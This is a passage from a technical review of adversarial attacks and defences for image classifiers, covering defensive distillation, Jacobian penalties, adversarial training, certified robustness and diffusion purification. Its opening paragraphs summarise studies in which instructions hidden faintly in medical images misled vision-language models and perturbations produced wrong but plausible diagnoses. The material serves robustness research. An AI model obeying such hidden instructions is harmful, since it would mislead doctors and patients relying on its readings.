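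Prompt injection is much simpler than a Jacobian-based attack because the attacker needs neither a Jacobian nor a surrogate model. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in medical images, too faint for people to notice easily. All four models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were susceptible.

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tried to make transferred perturbations more effective and harder for doctors to spot. Their attack changes the background by up to 16/255, leaves the area a doctor would examine untouched, and draws the surrogate's attention away from the diseased area. A language model scored how well each attack produced a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The average score was 0.79 out of 1 against InternVL, an open model, and just under 0.5 against Gemini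 2.5 Pro.

Reducing the limit to 4/255 lowered Gemini's score only to 0.33. That comparison doesn't include a score for unaltered images, so some of the 0.33 may come from mistakes Gemini would have made anyway.

Some models that combine images with text seem less vulnerable. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that kept high accuracy under moderate FGSM perturbations and lost it only under large ones. However, FGSM is a weak test, and the classifier may have relied on the radiologist's written report, which it received along with the image. In some of the published examples, the report states the main finding. Replacing words in the report with supposed synonyms could also mislead the classifier, although one altered report contained the phrase "cold-shoulder megacardia", which a doctor would probably question.

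## Defences that reduce a classifier's sensitivity

In the linear approximation, the shortest perturbation that moves an image across the boundary between two classes has length g / ‖w‖, where g is the gap between their logits and w is the difference between their Jacobian rows. A defender who halves w and keeps g the same doubles the length an attacker needs. Halving every logit doesn't change this length, because it halves both g and w. Researchers have tried to make classifiers less sensitive by training them on softened labels and by penalising large derivatives.

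### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, designed defensive distillation and tested it against the saliency map attack. The method divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. At T = 1, the toy classifier's logits of 3.0, 2.7 and 1.0 give probabilities of 0.53, 0.39 and 0.07. At T = 10, they give 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. The defender then follows four steps:

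1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The second network trains on the recorded probabilities, or soft labels, which can reflect that a badly written 7 looks partly like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected training on these labels to prevent overconfident predictions and make the network's output change more smoothly around each image. They also showed that, for fixed logits, the derivatives of the probabilities shrink as T rises. But the finished network runs at T = 1, where this argument no longer applies directly. They suggested that the lower sensitivity persists in the weights, but said this needed further analysis.

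They attacked 100 images from each dataset with nine targets per image and let the attack change up to 112 input values.

| Training temperature | MNIST: attack success | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

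### How distillation hid the gradients

A network trained at T = 100 must produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same probabilities. At T = 1, these large logits make it extremely confident. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the absolute logits on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

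Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 100 has the same effect. The cat logit now exceeds the dog logit by 30, so dog's probability falls from 0.39 to about 10⁻¹³, and the largest entry in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss falls from 1.33 to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. An attack that follows this gradient has almost no signal to use, even though the image is as close to the boundary as before. The row difference has also grown a hundredfold, so the distance is still 30 / 447 = 0.067.

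Papernot and colleagues reported that at a distillation temperature of 100, the mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and become zero when smaller still. They took the tiny gradients as evidence of robustness, but while gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, the share of pixels the attack had to change on MNIST rose only from 1.55% to 14.08%.

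The saliency map attack failed on distilled networks because Papernot and colleagues ran it on the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T before computing the probabilities, which restored usable derivatives without changing the order of the classes. They also replaced the product in the saliency score with a difference and searched single pixels instead of pairs. On MNIST at T = 100, the revised attack reached its target in 96.4% of attempts and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so these figures don't show that distillation makes a network weaker.

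Larger logits don't fully explain why these attacks fail on distilled networks. The original saliency map attack also failed when it used the logits, which Carlini and Wagner attributed to the logits' size. But multiplying every derivative by 100 leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged, so distillation must have altered the network in some other way too. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM succeed either, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

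In a longer paper from the same year, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with a loss based on differences between logits, which doesn't flatten out when the network is confident. All their targeted attacks succeeded. The table shows the average size of the perturbations for random targets, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
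|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value. Their MNIST results support this better than their CIFAR-10 results. On MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had no effect on the size of the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had to be nearly twice as large with distillation as without it, but at 0.023 they were still smaller than 6/255, which is below the usual limit for a faint change.

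An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner computed perturbations on an ordinary MNIST network and continued until the target class's logit exceeded all the others by a wide margin. With a margin of 40, nearly all the perturbations also misled a distilled network. A margin of 20 was enough to mislead a second ordinary network, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

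In this kind of failure, which researchers call gradient masking, the defence makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* says distillation can be seen as an example. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), members of the original team later revised the method to avoid the problem.

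### Penalising the size of the Jacobian

A more direct approach adds the size of the Jacobian to the training loss. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, first train a network in the ordinary way, then continue with the loss

cross-entropy + λ √(sum of ‖J(x)‖²_F over the training images)

The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. For the toy classifier, the squares add up to 15, so the norm is 3.87. λ sets the weight of the penalty. Distillation looked secure because it enlarged the logits, but J contains derivatives of the logits, so enlarging them would increase this penalty. Logits 100 times larger would give a norm of 387. A network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its logits, but this would make its correct predictions less confident, which increases the cross-entropy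 loss.

#### From the norm to a distance

The link between the norm and the shortest successful perturbation follows from the formula g / ‖w‖. The row difference w can't be longer than the lengths of the two rows added together. For two rows with a fixed sum of squared lengths, that total is greatest when the rows are equally long, so

‖w‖ ≤ √2 × √(‖row 1‖² + ‖row 2‖²) ≤ √2 ‖J‖_F

The second step holds because the full matrix includes both rows. Dividing the smallest gap between the correct class and any rival by this limit gives the bound that Jakubovitz and Giryes derive:

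shortest perturbation ≥ smallest gap / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

For the toy classifier, the bound is 0.3 / (1.41 × 3.87) = 0.055, and the true distance is 0.067.

On a real network, the bound is accurate only where the linear approximation is, because it uses the Jacobian at the original image. Suppose that in some direction the lead of the correct class is 0.3 and falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of distance. The linear approximation puts the boundary 3 units away. If the slope steepens to 10 after a distance of 0.02, the lead reaches zero after only 0.05. A guarantee would need a limit on the slope everywhere the attacker can go, but the penalty applies only at the training images. Papernot and colleagues raised this objection to derivative penalties when they introduced distillation, although their own argument also relied on derivatives at a single point.

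Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average norm of the Jacobian at original MNIST images and at MNIST images that DeepFool had perturbed. They compared their penalty with adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled perturbed images to the training set.

| Training | Norm at original images | Norm at perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 |
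| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 |

Adversarial training left the norm at the original images unchanged but almost stopped it from rising nearby. The penalty made the norm much smaller at both the original and perturbed images, but it was still about 75% higher at the perturbed ones. The table doesn't include the gaps between logits, so it can't show how far away the boundaries were.

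Jakubovitz and Giryes report that their penalty protected against FGSM and DeepFool better than adversarial training or two other derivative penalties on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. It was competitive against the saliency map attack, and combining it with adversarial training improved the results. However, they compared it with Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 form of adversarial training, not with the training against PGD that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017. They also tested it against FGSM, which is a weaker attack than PGD.

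#### Making the penalty affordable

Jakubovitz and Giryes's formula uses every row of the Jacobian, so it requires one backward pass per class at each training step, although they describe the extra computation as a single backpropagation step. One pass per class is manageable for ten classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000.

A random projection reduces this to a single pass. The defender draws a random vector r of length 1, with one entry per class, and differentiates the sum of the logits weighted by r. This gives a random mixture of the Jacobian's rows. If there are C classes, then on average over all r

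C × ‖mixture‖² = ‖J‖²_F

The toy classifier shows why in a simpler case, where r picks one row at random. The squared lengths of the cat, dog and fox rows are 6, 6 and 3, which sum to the correct value, 15. Multiplying each by three, the number of rows, gives estimates of 18, 18 and 9, which average 15. Any one estimate can be far off, but training averages over many images and steps.

Penalising the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, also takes just one extra pass. But it measures something different, because the weights in the mixture now come from the network's probabilities and vanish when the network is confident. For the toy classifier with logits 100 times larger, the input-gradient penalty would be almost zero even though the boundary is no further away. Input-gradient regularisation was one of the two other derivative penalties that Jakubovitz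 and Giryes tested.

### Why attacks follow the dominant singular vectors

A small input perturbation can change the outputs greatly only along directions in which the Jacobian has a large singular value. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) showed that PGD tends to find such directions without computing a singular value decomposition.

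PGD works much like power iteration, the method that Khrulkov and Oseledets used to find singular vectors. PGD's forward pass shows how the perturbation has changed the logits, and its backward pass turns that change into a new direction in the image. Roth and colleagues proved that training against PGD is equivalent to penalising the Jacobian's largest response if three conditions hold:

- The network is exactly linear over the whole range of allowed perturbations.
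- The step size is so large that each step overrides the previous ones.
- The attack maximises the distance between the original and perturbed logits, and not the usual classification loss.

Real attacks don't meet these conditions exactly, so Roth and colleagues also compared PGD perturbations with the singular vectors of the last hidden layer's Jacobian for 200 CIFAR-10 test images. The perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors and less with the lower-ranked ones. The alignment weakened as the perturbations grew, as expected when the linear approximation becomes less accurate.

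They then trained networks with a penalty on the square of the Jacobian's largest singular value, which they estimated by power iteration for each training image. These networks were about as robust to PGD attacks as adversarially trained ones. Both types of training also kept the largest singular value low around each image, while in the ordinary network it grew quickly with distance from the image. This addresses the main weakness of penalizing derivatives at a single point, at least over the distances tested.

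Both defences reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The smaller of the two networks tested classified 93.5% of these images correctly after ordinary training, 83.6% after adversarial training and 84.6% with the penalty. Roth and colleagues had set the penalty's strength to match the accuracy of adversarial training, so these figures don't show that one method reduces accuracy less than the other. The penalty also doesn't save computing time, since both methods need about the same number of passes through the network.

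Limiting the singular values of the weight matrices takes much less computation, but the penalised network lost about as much ordinary accuracy as the others and gained little robustness. The gain was probably small because the product of the singular values can be far above the network's real sensitivity near the training images.

#### The case against single-step penalties

Roth and colleagues argue that the input gradient and FGSM each correspond to a single pass, which is usually not enough to find the dominant singular vector. Penalising the input gradient could therefore fail to reduce the classifier's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction.

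The earlier toy matrix with singular values of 5, 3 and 0 illustrates this. If its two outputs are the logits of two classes, cross-entropy always gives them equal and opposite weights. The gradient then points along (1, −1, 4), the singular vector with a value of 3. Penalizing the gradient would not reduce sensitivity along the direction with a value of 5.

But moving along the dominant vector raises both logits by the same amount, so it can't change the prediction. Missing that vector matters only if moving along it changes the differences between logits, which is more likely with many classes. The gradient depends mostly on the strongest competing class at the current input, and an attack that recomputes the gradient at every step can switch to another class.

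Roth and colleagues didn't train a network with an input-gradient penalty, so their experiments support the explanation only indirectly. Their networks used ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so derivatives at one point can be a poor guide to those nearby. An activation function whose slope changes gradually might make a single-point penalty more reliable.

They also expect a penalty on the Frobenius norm to work less well than one on the largest singular value, but they didn't test this either. Their paper describes the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, but it is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the toy matrix it is √(25 + 9) ≈ 5.83. The norm is never smaller than the largest singular value, so keeping it small limits sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, though the penalty also acts on less sensitive directions.

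### Reinforcing RisingAttacK's directions

Paniagua and colleagues suggest turning RisingAttacK into a defence, but leave this for future work. A defender would compute the adversarial Jacobian's right singular vectors with the largest singular values, then make the network more robust along those directions or target them in adversarial training.

The results of Roth and colleagues give the idea some support for ordinary attacks. For ordered lists, though, the largest singular values may be the wrong ones to reduce. In the earlier example, where the attacker wants fox first, dog second and cat last, the singular values are 4.96 and 1.55, and the shortest perturbation has length 1.07. The table shows the effect of halving one singular value while leaving the gaps between logits unchanged.

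| Singular value halved | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.07 |
| The larger one | 1.09 |
| The smaller one | 2.13 |

Halving the larger singular value lengthens the perturbation by only about 1%, because the attack hardly uses that direction, whereas halving the smaller one doubles the perturbation's length. A Frobenius penalty reduces all the singular values, so it might defend better against ordered attacks, although it penalises the largest values most.

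The directions also depend on the attacker's list. For K = 20 on ImageNet, there are about 10⁶⁰ ordered lists for each image, so a defender could train on only a tiny sample of them, and the protection might not extend to the rest. For each sampled list, the attack's method computes 121 Jacobian rows, far more than the single pass a random projection needs.

RisingAttacK would be a useful test for masked gradients. It works with logits, so multiplying them all by 100 scales both sides of its constraints equally and leaves the solution almost unchanged. But it relies on a linear approximation, which could be wrong for a network that is flat at the image and steep just beyond it. A fair test of the proposed defence would therefore also include gradient-free attacks and perturbations made on other networks.

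## Adversarial training, certified robustness and image purification

Penalising derivatives makes a classifier less sensitive near its training images. Adversarial training, which uses correctly labelled perturbed images, works more directly.

### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues expressed adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

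The inner maximum is an attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss L on image x with label y. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce that loss. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to start again at every training step.

In the toy classifier, cat leads dog by 0.3, and the absolute entries of the row difference add up to 8. With ε = 0.05, the attack can cut the lead by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, so the network trains on an image where cat trails by 0.1. To classify that image correctly, the network has to raise the original lead above 0.4 or bring the sum below 6. Adversarial training therefore reduces sensitivity, as a Jacobian penalty does, but over the whole range the attack searches instead of at one point.

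Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the common CIFAR-10 recipe of ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. They estimate that each training step then takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by training mostly on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In one test, shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels a side saved 75% of the computation and lowered accuracy under PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%.

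Longer training doesn't always improve robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on test images peaked just after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, and then declined.

### The best results and what they cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models. The first three rows below show the most robust models in that survey, and the last row shows the largest network that Wang and colleagues trained.

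| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL ViT-g | 83.9% | 71.0% |

MeanSparse adjusts a network after training to suppress small variations in its features. AdvXL's result comes from its developers' own tests, which used the same attacks and 5,000 test images as RobustBench. RobustBench listed no model newer than 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, so it may be missing better networks.

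For comparison, RobustBench recorded 0% for an undefended CIFAR-10 network in 2020 and 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

These figures apply only up to the stated limit. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 47.0% at 8/255 but 22.3% at 16/255, the limit used in many transfer experiments. Robustness can extend to other norms. Wang and colleagues report that AdvXL, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, had 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of length 2 and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks of size 75.

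Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the robust one was less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier gets 0.5% of images wrong and the most robust network gets 6.4% wrong, almost 13 times as many.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training. The best ordinary classifiers differ in design from the robust ones. The same-design comparison may underestimate how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on extra images, which usually improves ordinary accuracy too.

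#### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. Settings chosen with such formulas raised the CIFAR-10 record from 71% to 73.7%.

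The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance near 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Extrapolating that far is imprecise, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the gap would still be a millionfold.

The ceiling may come partly from the test itself. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and averaged about 64% accuracy. With help from GPT-4's answers, they judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some showed a different object, so the networks' answers were arguably right even though they were marked wrong.

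Three members of the research team are a small sample and not an independent one, and they also misread some of the unaltered images. Still, the result weakens the usual assumption that people can always recognise the object at 8/255. On tiny images, an attack strong enough to fool a robust network can also change what a person sees.

### How researchers test a defence

A robust accuracy is only as good as the attack behind it. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

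- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted Auto-PGD, which aims at one rival class after another and uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, much as DeepFool does.
- Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses only the classifier's scores.

The logits ratio prevents the vanishing gradients that made defensive distillation look secure. In its basic form, it divides the true class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In the toy classifier, that is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, the ratio is 30 / 200, which is still 0.15, so the gradient doesn't vanish.

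AutoAttack's results seem fairly reliable for adversarially trained networks. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% under PGD in 2017, close to the 44.0% that RobustBench later recorded. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that BETA, a separately designed attack, matches AutoAttack's performance.

AutoAttack is less reliable against defences that add randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each image. RobustBench excludes both kinds because they often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Testing them requires an adaptive attack designed for the particular defence.

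If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, that suggests the reported accuracy is too high, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, checks for a discrepancy between the two, with a threshold of 0.15. Another warning sign is accuracy that doesn't fall towards zero as the perturbation limit grows, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture.

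### A defence that failed an adaptive attack

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which seemed to achieve high robustness without adversarial training. The defence makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise to them, and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its combining rule, CrossMax, normalises the layers' scores and outputs the third-highest score for each class. The layer that supplies this score can change abruptly as the image changes, so the gradient is a poor guide for an attack.

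Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and confirmed that it did well under AutoAttack. But they also found two signs of gradient masking. The loss around an image had huge spikes, and the spikes largely disappeared when they held the random noise fixed.

They also tested the original attack on a network whose last layer they had retrained so that every image had a misclassified neighbour within the attacker's reach. The attack found that neighbour in only 60% of cases, so it was too weak to show that the real defence worked.

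Their own attack used PGD and known techniques. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255 as they added each technique.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
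| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax in the attacker's copy of the defence made the largest difference. Perturbations computed on this modified copy transferred to the real defence and worked better against it than perturbations computed on it directly.

Fort found an error in the first version of this reply. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output, so the total change could be ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program. Their corrected results don't cover a version of the defence that also used adversarial training, because its developers hadn't released it.

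Fort and Lakshminarayanan also pointed out that attacks on their network produced recognisable patterns, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Robust networks often have this property, but a network can have it without being robust. A 2020 method called Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks trained the Jacobian to resemble a natural image, but its robust accuracy on RobustBench was 0.26%.

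### Guarantees from random noise

A certified defence proves that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the classifier's answer, so the result doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing does this for large networks. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies receives that label, and p is above one half, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

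R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary at distance d from the image. The share of noisy copies on the image's side is Φ(d/σ), so a share of 90% means d is 1.28σ. Moving the image that distance straight toward the boundary puts it on the boundary and splits the vote evenly. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so with the same share and a boundary of any other shape, the attacker needs a perturbation at least as long.

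The table gives the radius for σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of noisy copies with the top label | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

The defender can't classify every possible noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. If all 1,000 copies in a sample receive the same label, p is at least 0.001^(1/1000) = 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computing increases the radius by only about 55%.

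More noise also extends the radius for a given share, but it makes the copies harder to classify, so the defender usually trains the network on noisy images.

When a change is spread over a whole photograph, a guarantee in the ℓ2 norm covers it only if it is very faint. If all 150,528 values change by the same amount, an ℓ2 length of 0.64 allows each value to change by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.4/255. The ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1.

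#### Limiting how much a network can amplify a change

A defender can also get a guarantee without noise by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the most it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. If the logits never move more than L times as far as the image does, then

shortest successful perturbation ≥ gap / (√2 × L)

This resembles the bound of Jakubovitz and Giryes, but L applies everywhere, not just at one image. The toy classifier has the same Jacobian everywhere, so its L is that Jacobian's largest singular value, 3.17. The guaranteed distance is 0.3 / (1.41 × 3.17) = 0.067, almost exactly the true distance.

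For a deep network, L is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values, but this bound is usually far too loose. Ten layers with a value of 1.5 each give a bound of about 58, which would make the guarantee too small to be useful. Designers can instead force every layer's largest singular value to be at most 1. L is then at most 1 too, provided the steps between layers don't stretch distances.

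This takes only one pass per image, with no sampling. However, the constraint makes it harder for the network to separate similar images from different classes, because their logits can't be further apart than the images are.

### Cleaning the image first

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation from the image. Even JPEG compression can disrupt an attack that doesn't allow for it. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain PGD attack on VGG-19 succeeded on only 2.1% of images after compression, while DTA, a 2023 attack, still succeeded on 68.8%.

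Diffusion-based purification is more thorough. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The defender adds enough noise to the input image to mask the perturbation, removes the noise with the model, and passes the result to the classifier. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, and too much destroys the details that identify the object.

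To attack this defence, the attacker needs a gradient through all the cleaning steps. By the chain rule,

gradient at the original image = gradient at the cleaned image × J_T × … × J₂ × J₁

where J₁ to J_T are the Jacobians of the steps in the order they run. Storing every step's calculations takes too much memory, so earlier tests used approximations. Some ran fewer, longer steps, and others replaced the cleaning process with something simpler when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA. The developers of DiffPure, an early diffusion defence, used the adjoint method, which, according to *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), tends to overestimate robustness.

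In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed the exact gradient. They saved only the image and the random noise at each step, then recalculated the steps one at a time while working backwards. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Purifier | Unaltered images | Published result of an earlier test | Exact gradient |
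|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion, as in DiffPure | 93.3% | 70.6% | 42.7% |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.9% | 54.7% | 35.3% |
| Energy-based model | 85.7% | not given | 6.1% |

The energy-based purifier also cleans images in many random steps, but without a diffusion model.

Randomness can distort these tests in either direction. A test that counts an attack as successful as soon as one random cleaning leads to an error makes the defence look weaker than it is. Du and colleagues instead averaged the predictions from 50 cleanings. When they checked a rival attack, DiffAttack, this way, continuous diffusion had an accuracy of 61.6%, compared with the 46.9% that DiffAttack's developers had reported.

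Other recent work also lowers the early estimates. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a revised estimate of 45.8%. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier that used only nine diffusion steps. Its worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or about nine of the 64 images tested. Even with so few images, the test took two days on two data-centre graphics processors.

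Diffusion purification still offers some protection, since an undefended classifier has almost no accuracy at this limit. But 42.7% accuracy is well below the 75.3% of the best adversarially trained network.

Tests of newer purifiers still use approximate gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026) approximates them with BPDA, and *NADD* (2026) does so with fewer, longer diffusion steps. *PurSAMERE* avoids the difficulty of evaluating a random defence, because its purifier can run without randomness and its tests give the attacker the random seed. Until someone attacks these defences with exact gradients, their reported accuracies are best treated as upper estimates.

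### Transferred perturbations and ranked lists

The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues resisted transferred perturbations better than it resisted direct attacks, but the translation-invariant attack from 2019 usually succeeded against eight defences. The 2026 paper on inverse gradient samples reports that its attack works better against adversarially trained models than earlier attacks did.

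Some of the perturbations used to test PurSAMERE were computed on the classifier without the purifier, and these resemble transferred perturbations. No separate transfer test is needed for a certificate, because it covers every perturbation within its radius, whichever model the attacker used to compute it.

RisingAttacK's published tests used only undefended networks, but results for ordinary attacks restrict what ordered attacks can do. A successful ordered attack of this kind always changes the top prediction, so if no perturbation within a given size limit can change that prediction, no ordered attack within that limit can succeed.

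AdvXL's accuracy falls from 83.9% to 71.0% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255. If AutoAttack found every vulnerable image, an ordered attack within that limit could succeed on at most 15% of the images that AdvXL normally classifies correctly, however short its target list.

RisingAttacK has no such limit. For lists of 20 classes, even on an undefended ResNet-50, its largest change to any value averaged about 7/255 and the ℓ2 length of its perturbations averaged 3.75. Certifying robustness to perturbations of that length with randomised smoothing would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.21, more than the whole brightness range, even if 99.9% of the noisy copies received the right label. Testing RisingAttacK on an adversarially trained network would show how much larger the perturbations must be to succeed, and whether people would notice them.
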